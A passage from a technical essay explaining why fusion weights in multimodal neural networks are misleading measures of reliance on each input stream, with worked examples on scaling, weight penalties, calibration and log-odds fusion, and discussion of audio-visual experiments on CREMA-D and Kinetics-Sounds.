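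Differences in depth can also make fusion weights misleading. Suppose both inputs have the same spread, and audio passes through two weights with a product of 4 while video passes through three with a product of 5. If each chain is balanced, so that its weights are equal, the fusion weight is 2 for audio and the cube root of 5, about 1.71, for video. Audio then has the larger fusion weight even though it has the smaller effect. This matters in practice because models that pair a deep image network with a shallow one for clinical records are common.

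The conservation result also needs assumptions that many fusion models break:

- The units must be homogeneous, which rules out sigmoid and tanh.
- The steps must be infinitely small. For ordinary gradient descent, Du and colleagues prove approximate balance only for factorising a matrix into two low-rank factors, with step sizes that shrink over time.
- There must be no explicit penalty on the weights, since weight decay changes the difference that would otherwise stay constant.
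- The weights must start small, or at least start balanced.
- Both layers must train, at the same learning rate. A frozen encoder keeps whatever scale it had, and the fusion weights have to adapt to it.

The fourth assumption often fails because the encoder was pre-trained. Suppose the encoder weight *e* starts at 3 because of earlier training, the new fusion weight *w* starts at 0.1, and the task requires their product to be 6. Since *w*² − *e*² stays at −8.99, training ends with *e* ≈ 3.46 and *w* ≈ 1.73. If both weights had started small and equal, both would end at about 2.45. The stream has the same effect on the output in both cases, but its fusion weight is about 30% smaller with the pre-trained encoder.

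One can also use quantities that rescaling can't change, which avoids the question of how training chose the scale. *Path-SGD* (2015) multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output. A factor of *c* in one layer cancels the 1/*c* in the next, so the products stay the same. The paper uses these products to build a training penalty, and shows that it equals the smallest value of a certain per-unit penalty over all rescaled versions of the network. Adding up the products for only the paths that start in the video would give a measure for the video stream. This measure would still depend on the units of the raw video, and it wouldn't account for paths that cancel each other out.

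### One penalty for streams of different scales

So far, scale has changed the weights without changing the model. When a developer penalises large weights during training, scale can also change what the model learns, because a stream with large features needs only small weights to make a given contribution and so incurs a smaller penalty.

The two copies from the previous section show the effect at its plainest. Suppose the audio feature equals the label, and the video feature is the same signal multiplied by 4. To reproduce the label, the weights must satisfy

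(audio weight) + 4 × (video weight) = 1.

Of all the weight pairs that produce the same score, the one with the smallest sum of squares has weights of 1/17 for audio and 4/17 for video. Video then supplies 16/17 of the score, or 94%, compared with half when the scales are equal. An L1 penalty gives audio a weight of zero.

If the streams carry different information, the weights and the contributions can point in opposite directions. Let the label be the sum of two unrelated signals, each with a variance of 1. Audio records one of them as it is, and video records the other multiplied by 4. The correct weights are 1 and 0.25. *Ridge regression*, which minimises the average squared error plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights, gives the following result when that multiple is 1:

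| Stream | Weight | Contribution, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 | 50% |
| Video | 4/(16 + 1) ≈ 0.24 | 94% |

The penalty has halved the audio contribution and barely changed the video contribution. The video contribution now varies almost twice as much as the audio contribution, but someone reading the weights would conclude that the model relies twice as much on audio.

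These calculations assume fixed features, as with frozen encoders. If the encoders are still training and only the fusion layer has a penalty, training can enlarge an encoder's features and shrink the fusion weights applied to them, so the penalty need not limit any stream's contribution. Penalising the encoders as well prevents this.

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, penalise both. Their method trains all the streams together with one shared penalty strength and calculates each stream's relevance score from the L2 norm of its fusion weights. In one setting, the score is the stream's norm divided by the sum of all the norms. In preliminary experiments, they found that the scores could be misleading, especially when the network produced high activations for some streams, so they added a normalisation step. This is useful evidence because they had designed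 their model so that the weights would be interpretable.

Varshneya and colleagues found a related problem with blocks. Their model can include a block for the interaction between two streams, whose features are all the products of one stream's features with the other's. If the audio encoder learns to output a constant 1 as one of its features, multiplying it by a video feature gives the video feature back. The interaction block can then replace the separate blocks. If this takes a weight of 3 for audio and 4 for video, the norms of the separate blocks add up to 7, but the norm of a single block holding both weights is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A penalty on the sum of the norms is therefore smaller for the single block. On synthetic data, they found high scores for interactions even where the data contained none.

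### Scale and the order of learning

Even without a penalty, a stream with larger features tends to learn faster. In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) study linear networks in which each stream has its own layers before fusion. When these networks start from small weights, they learn one stream, pause, and then learn the other.

The network first learns the stream that has the larger covariance with the target. For a single feature uncorrelated with the other stream's, this covariance is the feature's correct weight times its variance, while the spread of its contribution to the output is the correct weight times its standard deviation. For a given correct weight, the speed of learning therefore grows with the square of the standard deviation, but the contribution grows only in proportion to it. If the target is 2*a* + 0.5*v*,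 with the standard deviations used earlier, the covariances are 0.5 for audio and 8 for video, so audio takes 16 times as long to learn. If the correct video weight is 0.2 instead, the covariances are 0.5 and 3.2, and the network still learns video first, even though audio now makes the larger contribution, with a spread of 1 against 0.8. Zhang and colleagues call this a superficial preference, since the network starts with the stream that matters less to the output.

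With enough training and data, the network still reaches the correct weights, but a developer who stops during the pause gets a model that ignores audio. The early weights are also unreliable when the streams are correlated, because the network uses the stream it learns first to stand in for part of the other. If the correlation is positive, the first stream's weight overshoots and later comes down. This alone could explain an early lead that shrinks, like that of the thermal images in the bridge-deck study, although that model was far more complicated.

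The effect can become permanent. When one stream is an exact multiple of the other, the network never learns the slower one. When the network has too many parameters for the amount of data, a long delay between learning the two streams means that training either overfits the first or underfits the second. The theory covers linear networks trained on squared error, though simulations of some ReLU networks closely matched its predictions.

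### Standardised coefficients

An obvious fix is to multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation, which gives a *standardised coefficient*. (Statisticians often also divide by the outcome's standard deviation, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Multiplying a feature by *c* multiplies its standard deviation by *c* and divides its weight by *c*, so the standardised coefficient stays the same. In the example *z* = 2*a* + 0.5*v*, the standardised coefficient is 1 for audio and 2 for video.

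Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to rescale inputs by their standard deviations. Gelman defends rescaling as a routine default because the usual alternative is to keep whatever units are in the data file. In his regression of Americans' party identification, the raw coefficient for being Black is −0.98, twice the size of the 0.49 for the parents' party. After rescaling, the parents' party has the larger coefficient, 1.66, because it varies over a scale of several points. Gelman divides numeric inputs by two standard deviations instead of one to make them comparable with yes-or-no inputs left as 0 and 1. A yes-or-no input that is equally often 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a step from 0 to 1 is two standard deviations. The same adjustment would help with a fusion layer that combines a continuous image score with yes-or-no clinical facts.

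The best-known objection to standardised coefficients is that they combine how strongly an input affects the outcome with how much the input varies in the sample, which researchers want to keep separate. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) made this case to epidemiologists in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* calls the problem an "Achilles' torso" to stress how serious it is.

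In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, King (1986) fits a line to three observations and gets a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. He then adds a fourth observation that lies exactly on the line but far from the others. The slope remains 0.25, but the standardised coefficient almost doubles because the spread of the data has changed. King also argues that standardising adds no information, so inputs that had no common unit before still have no basis for comparison afterwards. *Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models* (2005), a commentary for ecologists, identifies the hidden assumption that one standard deviation of one variable is equivalent to one standard deviation of another.

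These objections apply less to fusion layers than to epidemiology. An epidemiologist wants to know what a given dose does to a person, and the answer shouldn't depend on how much the dose varied among the people in the study. Output reliance is how much the output varies as a stream's input varies across the data, so a measure of it should reflect the spread of that input. King allows that standard deviations may be the natural unit for some psychological scales and attitude measures, and they seem even more natural for encoder features, which have no units at all.

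The objection still holds in part, because a standardised weight describes a model together with a dataset. Suppose a developer moves the example model to a site with fixed cameras, where the standard deviation of the video feature falls from 4 to 1. The spread of the contributions is now 1 for audio and 0.5 for video, so the ranking has reversed even though nobody has retrained the model. A hospital should therefore calculate the spread on its own patients. For researchers who don't want the result to depend on the sample, the ecologists' commentary suggests standardising by a "relevant range" of each variable, chosen for the question.

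Standardising doesn't solve the problem of correlated inputs. Gelman cites Bring's objection that an input's standard deviation is calculated with the other inputs free to vary, whereas its coefficient describes a change with the others held fixed. If two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, holding one fixed leaves the other with only 44% of its usual standard deviation. The commentary's own example, on plant cover at 90 sites after wildfires, shows why the coefficients can't divide the explained variance between inputs either. Elevation, shrub age and fire severity together explain 32.6% of the variance in cover. The parts that only one of them can explain add up to 17.3%, and the rest is shared.

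Standardising features one at a time isn't enough to measure a whole stream's contribution, because features within a block can be correlated. If two identical video features have weights of 5 and −5, each has a large standardised coefficient, but together they contribute nothing. Computing the stream's full logit contribution, V*v*, for every example and taking the standard deviation avoids this problem. With a softmax, one should first subtract each example's average contribution across the classes, so that amounts added equally to every logit don't count.

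## Uncalibrated outputs: what a weight on a prediction score measures

When a fusion layer combines the streams' finished predictions, their scales can still differ, even though probabilities always run from 0 to 1. A stream that outputs 95% may be right 95% of the time or only 73% of the time. A stream is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the clips it rates 80% likely to contain a dog do contain one. An overconfident stream outputs probabilities that are too extreme, and the fusion weights have to compensate. Even when every stream is calibrated, the best weights don't show which one is more informative.

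### Adding log-odds

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has log-odds of about 2.2. In a two-class model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two logits.

Suppose the label is yes or no, and the audio and video are independent given the label. This means that among clips with a dog, knowing the sound tells you nothing more about the picture, and likewise among clips without one. Bayes' rule then gives

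joint odds = audio likelihood ratio × video likelihood ratio × prior odds.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the stream's input is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at either stream. For the audio alone, the same rule gives

audio odds = audio likelihood ratio × prior odds,

so the audio likelihood ratio is the audio odds divided by the prior odds. Substituting this and the matching expression for video gives

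joint odds = audio odds × video odds / prior odds,

and taking logarithms gives

joint log-odds = audio log-odds + video log-odds − prior log-odds.

Each stream's log-odds already include the prior, so their sum counts it twice and one copy must be subtracted. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a scan and a blood test each raise the probability to 50% on their own. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and each test gives odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying the two tests' odds and dividing by the prior odds gives joint odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

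Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive the same rule for any number of classes and streams. They multiply the streams' probabilities for each class, divide by the class's prior probability once for every stream after the first, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

In this formula, both streams have a weight of 1, however informative they are. A weak but calibrated stream's predictions are rarely far from the prior, so it contributes little even with a weight of 1.

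### A strong stream and a weak one

A worked example shows how far apart the weights and the contributions can be. Let yes and no be equally common, so that the prior log-odds are 0. Each stream measures one number *x*, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The average of *x* is *d*/2 when the answer is yes and −*d*/2 when it is no, so *d* is the separation between the classes. The log-odds for a measurement are

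(*x* + *d*/2)²/2 − (*x* − *d*/2)²/2 = *d* × *x*.

If the strong stream has a separation of 3 and the weak one a separation of 0.5, they are right about 93% and 60% of the time on their own. The best combined score, 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, is the sum of the two streams' log-odds, so each has a weight of 1. But among examples with the same label, the contributions have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. Scrambling the strong stream would lower accuracy by 43 percentage points, and scrambling the weak one would lower it by about half a point.

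If the strong stream becomes overconfident by a factor of 3, it outputs log-odds of 3 (95%) when the evidence supports log-odds of 1 (73%). The best weight for it then falls to 1/3, which restores its original contribution. The weak stream's weight is still 1, so someone who reads the weights as reliance would conclude that the model relies three times as much on the weak stream as on the strong one.

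For independent streams, the best weight on a log-odds score corrects for misstated confidence. It is 1 for a calibrated stream, less than 1 for an overconfident one and more than 1 for an underconfident one. In this example, keeping both weights at 1 despite the overconfidence lowers accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.5%, so a search for the most accurate weights on a validation set could easily miss the correct ones.

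Weights do measure accuracy if the streams output only yes-or-no votes. When an independent stream that is right with probability *q* votes yes, it adds log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) to the joint log-odds, and a no vote subtracts the same amount. In the example, the votes would get weights of about 2.6 and 0.4. A vote is the same size whether the evidence is strong or weak, so the weight has to reflect how reliable the stream is. *OPERA* (2026), a method for analysing biomedical images, gives optimal weights of this form for combining experts whose probabilities it has already calibrated. If *q* is a stream's accuracy, using these weights on calibrated log-odds would count its accuracy twice, once in the score and once in the weight.

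### Weights that must add up to 1

Many designs require the weights to add up to 1, which changes what they measure. *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023) describes one such rule, which raises each classifier's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With two classes, the combined log-odds are a weighted average of the classifiers' log-odds. The paper describes the weights as reflecting each classifier's reliability.

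Whether they do depends on how the developer chooses the weights. For the calibrated strong and weak streams described earlier, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the highest accuracy, because the classes are equally common and only the ratio of the weights affects which class wins. If the developer instead minimises the log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers, the strong stream gets more than 90% of the weight. Equal weights would halve the strong stream's log-odds and make the model much too cautious, which raises the log loss more than losing most of the weak stream's contribution does.

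The same streams under the same constraint can therefore have equal weights or very unequal ones. Scaling the fused score by a single adjustable factor would restore equal weights under the log loss too. The shoulder study's weights also sum to 1, but its streams' logits were learned together with the weights and could grow to compensate.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct overconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number *T* before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 does the opposite. Developers choose the *T* that minimises the log loss on held-out validation data.

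*Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to twelve networks that sort Reddit posts into four mental-health categories. All twelve were overconfident, with temperatures between 1.32 and 1.52. If someone combined their raw logits, the difference in overconfidence alone would require weights that differed by at most 15%, far less than the factor of 3 in the example. But these networks had similar architectures, shared a training recipe and took the same text as input, so they had much more in common than an image network and a model of blood results do.

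Dividing a stream's logits by *T* is the same as multiplying them by a weight of 1/*T*. A fusion weight learned on uncalibrated logits therefore combines a correction for overconfidence with whatever else affects the best combination, and nobody can separate the two from the weight alone.

Temperature scaling never changes which class scores highest within a stream, but it can change the fused prediction. Suppose an overconfident stream outputs log-odds of 3 for "dog" where 1 would be correct, and a calibrated stream outputs −2. The raw sum is 1, which favours "dog", but after calibration the sum is −1, which favours "no dog".

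A temperature also can't correct a score that is too high or too low by a constant amount. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they combined pedestrian detectors for colour and thermal cameras. Tuning a temperature made almost no difference for two detectors they had trained themselves with the same architecture and annotations. When they added GAFF, an outside detector whose training they knew little about, both a temperature and a constant shift had large effects on the combined results.

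### Score fusion in speaker recognition and biometrics

Speaker recognition, where the task is to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, has long treated calibration as a job of its own. A common method is to fit a logistic regression to the scores of several systems:

fused score = *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂.

With one system, the same regression only calibrates the score, with *w* correcting its scale and *b* its offset. With several systems, it calibrates and combines the scores at once, so each weight reflects both a scale correction and the system's contribution to the combination, as with weights on uncalibrated logits. Researchers can separate the two steps by first fitting the one-system regression to each system. They often report log-likelihood ratios instead of log-odds, which can be added without subtracting a prior. Users can then add the prior that suits their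 case.

In biometrics, a fingerprint matcher might score similarity from 0 to 1,000 and a face matcher from 0 to 1. Developers therefore usually normalise the scores before adding them, for example by mapping each matcher's lowest and highest scores to 0 and 1, or by standardising them. This puts the scores on a common scale, but the same score from two matchers can still represent different strengths of evidence. In the Gaussian example, both measurements already have the same spread within each class, and their best weights are 3 and 0.5. After calibration, the best weights are 1 and 1. Only the weights on the normalised scores show which stream is more informative, because calibration builds that difference into the scores.

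### Averaging probabilities is a different rule

Many models average the streams' probabilities instead of adding their log-odds. The COVID-19 framework described earlier does this with its α, and so do many ensembles. The two rules can give very different answers: in the disease example, averaging 50% and 50% gives 50%, but the correct answer is 90%. A weighted average always lies between the two probabilities, so no positive weights that add up to 1 can fix this, and the best weights only minimize the overall error of the wrong formula.

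Even with equal weights, the streams don't contribute equally to an average. In the Gaussian example, the strong stream's probability varies nearly four times as much across the data as the weak stream's.

Chen and colleagues compared several rules on KAIST, a dataset of street scenes filmed with aligned colour and thermal cameras. The figures below are miss rates in percent, averaged over several false-alarm levels, so lower is better.

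| Method | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 14.56 | 27.42 | 18.67 |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.59 | 7.76 | 18.99 |
| Average of probabilities | 21.68 | 15.16 | 19.53 |
| Average of logits | 18.78 | 11.70 | 16.28 |
| Higher of the two scores | 13.25 | 6.42 | 10.78 |
| Learned weights on logits | 10.70 | 6.11 | 9.08 |
| Sum of logits | 10.21 | 5.45 | 8.62 |

Averaging the probabilities was worse overall than using either camera alone. Summing the logits, with both weights fixed at 1, did best. The colour camera was much better by day and the thermal camera much better at night. Because the same two weights worked well in both conditions, they can't be used to determine which camera the system depends on at a given hour.

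Summing and averaging logits gave such different results, even though the average is only half the sum, because sometimes only one camera detects a person. Chen and colleagues compare a pedestrian detected only by the colour camera, with a score of 0.85, with one detected by both cameras, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70. Averaging the probabilities gives the second pedestrian 0.75, which ranks below the first despite the extra evidence. Averaging the logits gives almost the same score. Adding the logits gives 0.90, which ranks the second pedestrian above the first.

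The comparison with learned weights is less clear. Chen and colleagues call the learned version marginally better, with a miss rate of 9.08 against 9.16 for the plain sum, but they list 8.62 for the plain sum in their results tables. Either way, learning the weights made little difference. On a second dataset, FLIR, learning them gave no improvement, which Chen and colleagues attribute to inconsistent annotations.

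Averaging also makes the result underconfident, even when every stream is calibrated. Let the label be 1 or 0. For a calibrated stream, the covariance between its probability and the label equals the variance of that probability. The covariance between the average of two such streams and the label is therefore the mean of their variances. Unless the streams always agree, the variance of their average is smaller than this mean. A straight-line fit of the label on the average then has a slope greater than 1, so the true frequencies are more extreme than the average suggests. This holds whether or not the streams are independent.

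The results of Boulila and colleagues fit this well. They calibrated each network, averaged the probabilities, and then fitted another temperature to the average. A temperature below 1 means that the average was underconfident:

| Networks averaged | Temperature for the average |
|---|---|
| One network | 1.00 |
| Three of one type (MentalRoBERTa) | 0.95 |
| Three of different types | 0.89 |
| All twelve | 0.83 |

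The correction was larger for the more varied ensembles, as expected if it depends on how much the networks disagree. For the three networks of different types, the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.0063 to 0.0033. Both gaps are small, but calibrating the individual networks was clearly not enough to calibrate the ensemble.

Averaging can also weight inputs implicitly, through the number of networks trained on each. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compares learned fusion layers with ensembles that average the logits of separately trained single-stream networks. Each network counts equally, so a developer who trains four audio networks and one video network gives audio 80% of the weight.

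### Streams that share noise

Bayes' rule gives each stream's log-odds a weight of 1 when the streams are independent given the label. Two cameras in the same fog, for example, share noise, so adding their log-odds counts some of the evidence twice. With duplicate streams, it counts all of the evidence twice. If two equally strong streams have noise with a correlation of 0.5, the best weights on their calibrated log-odds fall from 1 to 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67 each. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that learned weights could reduce the contributions of correlated streams.

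When the streams are unequal, the weak one can get a negative weight that is larger in magnitude than the strong one's. If the noise in the two streams has a correlation of 0.5, the best weights on their calibrated log-odds are about 1.22 for the strong stream and −2.67 for the weak one.

These numbers come from using the weak measurement twice. First, it provides evidence of its own, worth 0.5*x*₂. Second, it helps to clean the strong measurement. Subtracting half of *x*₂ from *x*₁ removes the noise that they share. This reduces the class separation from 3 to 2.75 and the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.75, so the cleaned measurement is worth 2.75/0.75 ≈ 3.67 times its value. The total is

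0.5*x*₂ + 3.67(*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂) ≈ 3.67*x*₁ − 1.33*x*₂.

The calibrated scores are 3*x*₁ and 0.5*x*₂, so the weights on them are 3.67/3 ≈ 1.22 and −1.33/0.5 ≈ −2.67.

The weak stream's weight is negative because the stream is more useful for cancelling noise than for its own evidence, which makes it partly a suppressor. The weight is large because calibration has shrunk the stream's log-odds to half its measurement, so subtracting a given amount of noise takes twice the weight. The strong stream's log-odds are three times its measurement, so its weight is smaller. Within each class, the strong stream's contribution varies much more, with a standard deviation of about 3.67 compared with 1.33 for the weak stream.

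The table compares the three versions of the example. In each pair, the strong stream comes first.

| Case | Best weights | Spread of contributions | Accuracy points lost by scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calibrated, independent noise | 1, 1 | 3, 0.5 | 43, 0.5 |
| Strong stream overconfident by a factor of 3 | 0.33, 1 | 3, 0.5 | 43, 0.5 |
| Both calibrated, noise correlated at 0.5 | 1.22, −2.67 | 3.67, 1.33 | 46, 2.6 |

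The weights rank the two streams equally in the first case and rank the weak stream higher in the other two. Both other measures rank the strong stream higher in all three cases.

The weak stream's best weight is zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the two separations, here 1/6, even though the stream is right 60% of the time by itself. Above that correlation, the best weight is negative. A softmax over the weights rules out negative values, so at a correlation of 0.5 the most accurate choice for such a model would be to give the weak stream as little weight as possible. The model would then be right about 93.3% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the best weights, and its weights would make the weak stream look useless. Keeping both weights at 1 would give 92.1%, which is lower than the strong stream's accuracy by itself.

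Correlation between detectors isn't always this harmful. When Chen and colleagues added a third detector that already used both cameras, and so was far from independent of the other two, the miss rate of their best version for KAIST fell from 8.50 to 7.66.

### What calibrating each stream first can repair

If a developer calibrates each stream before learning the weights on its log-odds, overconfidence no longer lowers a stream's weight. Rescaling a stream's logits no longer affects the weight either, because the calibration temperature cancels the rescaling. A learned weight far from 1 then suggests that the streams share evidence or noise, or that there were too few data to determine the weight. The weight still doesn't measure how informative a stream is or how much the model relies on it, because two independent calibrated streams both have a weight of 1 whatever their quality.

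Each stream needs its own calibration. *A Multi-Modal Framework with Cross-Subject Pseudo-Labeling and Semantic Alignment for Micro-Gesture Recognition* (2026) aims to prevent what it calls the "veto effect", in which an overconfident but wrong stream dominates the others. It divides every stream's logits by the same temperature, 2.5, then averages the probabilities with weights chosen by grid search. A shared temperature makes all the streams less extreme, but a stream that was three times as overconfident as another remains so, and the weights may still have to correct for the difference.

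Calibrating only the combined output can make the final probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't change the fusion weights or how to interpret them. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026), for example, fits its temperature after setting the fusion rule.

A temperature is also specific to the data used to fit it. When Boulila and colleagues applied their ensemble to another collection of Reddit posts, the average of the calibrated networks went from underconfident to overconfident. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the validation data, the streams may need new temperatures, and weights that made sense before may no longer do so.

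Good calibration on average can hide errors in particular groups of patients, but those errors are easy to misdiagnose. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) evaluates clinical fusion models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, here multiplied by 100. For one condition, the model MedFuse scored 76.07 on patients who had the condition and 1.02 on those who didn't. The paper attributes gaps like this to calibration error that fusion fails to remove. However, MedFuse's overall score of 7.99 implies that about 9% of patients had the condition, and a model that gave every patient a probability of 9% would be perfectly calibrated and still score about 82 and 1 on the two groups. The gap alone therefore shows that MedFuse has trouble telling the two groups apart, but not that it is miscalibrated.

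### Recent methods described as calibrated

Research on calibrated fusion has mostly tested whether it improves predictions, not whether the weights show which input a model relies on. Boulila and colleagues come closest to testing the weights themselves. They compared equal weights with learned ones, using a separate weight for each network and class. On validation data held out from the fitting, the learned weights did better in only two of five trials. Their F1 score was 0.003 higher on average, with most of the gain coming from a single trial, and on the test data they did very slightly worse. The networks all took the same text as input, so this is evidence about ensembles, not about different kinds of input. Still, it gives little reason to treat small differences between learned weights as meaningful.

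Other papers use "calibrated" in a different sense. In *Prediction-Layer Branch Calibration for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Xu and Dou (2026) use it to mean choosing how much weight to give each prediction in each example, and they measure accuracy and prediction error but not calibration error. In *JI-ADF*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) say their skin-lesion model calibrates each input's contribution, meaning that it computes new weights for each patient. Neither method calibrates the separate predictions before combining them, so the weights in both may still be compensating for overconfidence.

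In *CAT-GS*, Tamim, Khan and colleagues (2026) use the confidence of separately trained audio and video networks to control how fast each stream of a fusion model learns. They call this calibrated gating, although their main experiments set the temperature to 1, which leaves the confidence unchanged. In a separate test on recordings of emotional speech, the fusion model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.2% when they made the audio network overconfident, and to 84.4% when they made the audio network underconfident and the video network overconfident. This is evidence that miscalibration can affect training, but these gates act on the learning signal and are not weights on the finished predictions.

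A large weight can even indicate low reliance, as in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method drops each stream, measures how much the logits change, and makes the stream's weight inversely proportional to that change and to the stream's estimated noise. If two streams are equally noisy, the one the model depended on less gets the larger weight.

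## What audio-visual experiments show about unequal weights

Researchers have repeatedly found larger fusion weights on sound than on video in networks trained on both. Much of the evidence comes from CREMA-D, a dataset of 7,442 short clips in which 91 actors speak with one of six emotions. Another common dataset, Kinetics-Sounds, has about 19,000 ten-second clips of actions that people can see and hear, such as playing an instrument.

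There are two main explanations for the unequal weights. The older one is that networks learn sound faster, so the audio weights grow sooner. If that is right, large audio weights would at least be a sign that the model neglects video. The newer one is that audio and video features lead to weights of different sizes however the network is trained, in which case large audio weights might not be evidence of which input the model relies on.

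### Weights that grow at different speeds

Xu and colleagues, who introduced MMCosine, first trained an ordinary network on CREMA-D and recorded the norm of each stream's weights for each emotion. The audio norms grew much faster than the video norms. Both streams had 512 features, so the number of features can't explain the difference. Audio soon accounted for most of the model's accuracy, while the video stream remained poorly trained.

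They give two reasons why an early lead grows. First, both encoders learn from the same error in the logits, so once audio alone gets the training clips right, that error is close to zero and the video encoder has little left to learn from. Second, the error passes through the fusion weights on its way back to each encoder, so larger audio weights mean larger updates to the audio encoder.

MMCosine removes the norms from the calculation. It replaces each stream's logit contribution with the cosine of the angle between the stream's features and its weights for the class:

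logit = *s* × (cos θ_audio + cos θ_video),

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Neither stream can add more than *s* to a logit, however large its weights become.

To see what each encoder had learned, Xu and colleagues used *linear probes*, which are new linear classifiers trained on the features of a frozen encoder. All figures are accuracies on CREMA-D in percent:

| | Ordinary training | MMCosine |
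|---|---|---|
| Fused model | 60.08 | 63.44 |
| Audio probe | 56.32 | 48.66 |
| Video probe | 32.26 | 42.40 |
| Gap between probes | 24.06 | 6.26 |

The gap between the probes narrowed by 17.8 points, but 7.7 of those points came from the audio encoder getting worse. The fused model's gain of 3.36 points is about 25 clips in a validation set of roughly 744. These results are evidence that the treatment of norms affects what the encoders learn. They don't show that the original audio weights measured reliance on audio, because MMCosine changes the features, weights and gradients at once.

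The visual stream can dominate instead of audio, as it did on SSW60, a dataset of bird videos. MMCosine raised accuracy there from 73.32% to 75.95%, while two earlier methods for balancing the streams, OGM-GE and G-Blending, lowered it to 72.50% and 72.24%.

Zong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Online Logit Modulation*, found a similar pattern in the logits. On a dataset of emotional video clips, the norms of the audio and video logits both rose throughout training, but the audio norms rose faster. They interpret this as a sign that the network learns audio faster and may underfit video.

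One method multiplies each stream's logits by a coefficient, which it adjusts during training so that the logits reach a target norm. This scaling doesn't change how the stream ranks the classes. A stream gets a higher target if its validation loss has fallen a long way and is still close to its training loss, and a lower target if it is overfitting. On CREMA-D, the method reached 62.4% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for MMCosine and 51.7% for plain concatenation. An audio-only network reached 52.5%, so adding video by plain concatenation made the model slightly worse. On Kinetics-Sounds, the method reached 63.1%, MMCosine 61.5% and plain concatenation 59.8%.

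A steadily rising weight norm is hard to use as a measure because its value depends partly on when training stopped. Even after a network classifies its training clips correctly, further training can still lower the softmax loss by making the weights larger, which makes the predictions more confident.

### The same gap in separately trained models

In *Revisit Modality Imbalance at the Decision Layer*, Ma and Chen (2025) doubted that learning speed was the whole explanation. They posted this short report in October 2025 and do not seem to have revised it or published a follow-up.

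They first trained a concatenation model on each dataset, again with 512 features per stream, and plotted the L1 norms of the fusion weights as heatmaps. On both datasets, the audio half had clearly larger weights.

Next, they removed the competition between the encoders by training each one fully by itself, then put the two into a fused model and trained only the fusion layer. If audio had larger weights only because its encoder learned faster and held the video encoder back, the difference in weights should have disappeared, but it remained large on both datasets.

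Finally, they trained audio-only and video-only models and measured the weights of their last layers. The first four rows below are their figures, with weights in hundredths, and the ratios are calculated from them:

| | CREMA-D weights | CREMA-D logits | Kinetics-Sounds weights | Kinetics-Sounds logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-only model | 3.56 | 2.14 | 3.63 | 2.47 |
| Video-only model | 1.81 | 1.48 | 2.73 | 2.02 |
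| Joint model, audio | 2.13 | 1.89 | 3.01 | 2.83 |
| Joint model, video | 1.55 | 0.58 | 1.87 | 1.43 |
| Audio ÷ video, separate models | 1.97 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Audio ÷ video, joint model | 1.37 | 3.26 | 1.61 | 1.98 |

The paper's separate models show that mean weights can differ twofold even when two models rely equally on their inputs. The video-only and audio-only models each rely entirely on their one input, but on CREMA-D the mean weight is 0.0181 for the video-only model and 0.0356 for the audio-only model.

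The video-only model also has smaller weights (1.81) than the joint model has on audio (2.13). A fixed threshold for "heavy reliance" set between these two values would include the joint model's audio stream but exclude the video-only model, even though video is its only input.

### Where weights and logits disagree

The joint models show that the relative weights of audio and video can differ greatly from their relative contributions. On CREMA-D, the audio weights are 1.37 times the video weights, but the audio logits are 3.26 times the video logits. On Kinetics-Sounds, the ratios are 1.61 for weights and 1.98 for logits. The weights therefore suggest that audio dominates more on Kinetics-Sounds, even though its logit ratio is higher on CREMA-D.

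Joint training on CREMA-D also made the weights of the two streams more equal but their logits less equal. The audio-to-video ratio of the weights fell from 1.97 in the separate models to 1.37 in the joint one, while the ratio of the logits rose from 1.45 to 3.26. The audio weights fell by 40% and the video weights by only 14%, whereas the audio logits fell by 12% and the video logits by 61%.

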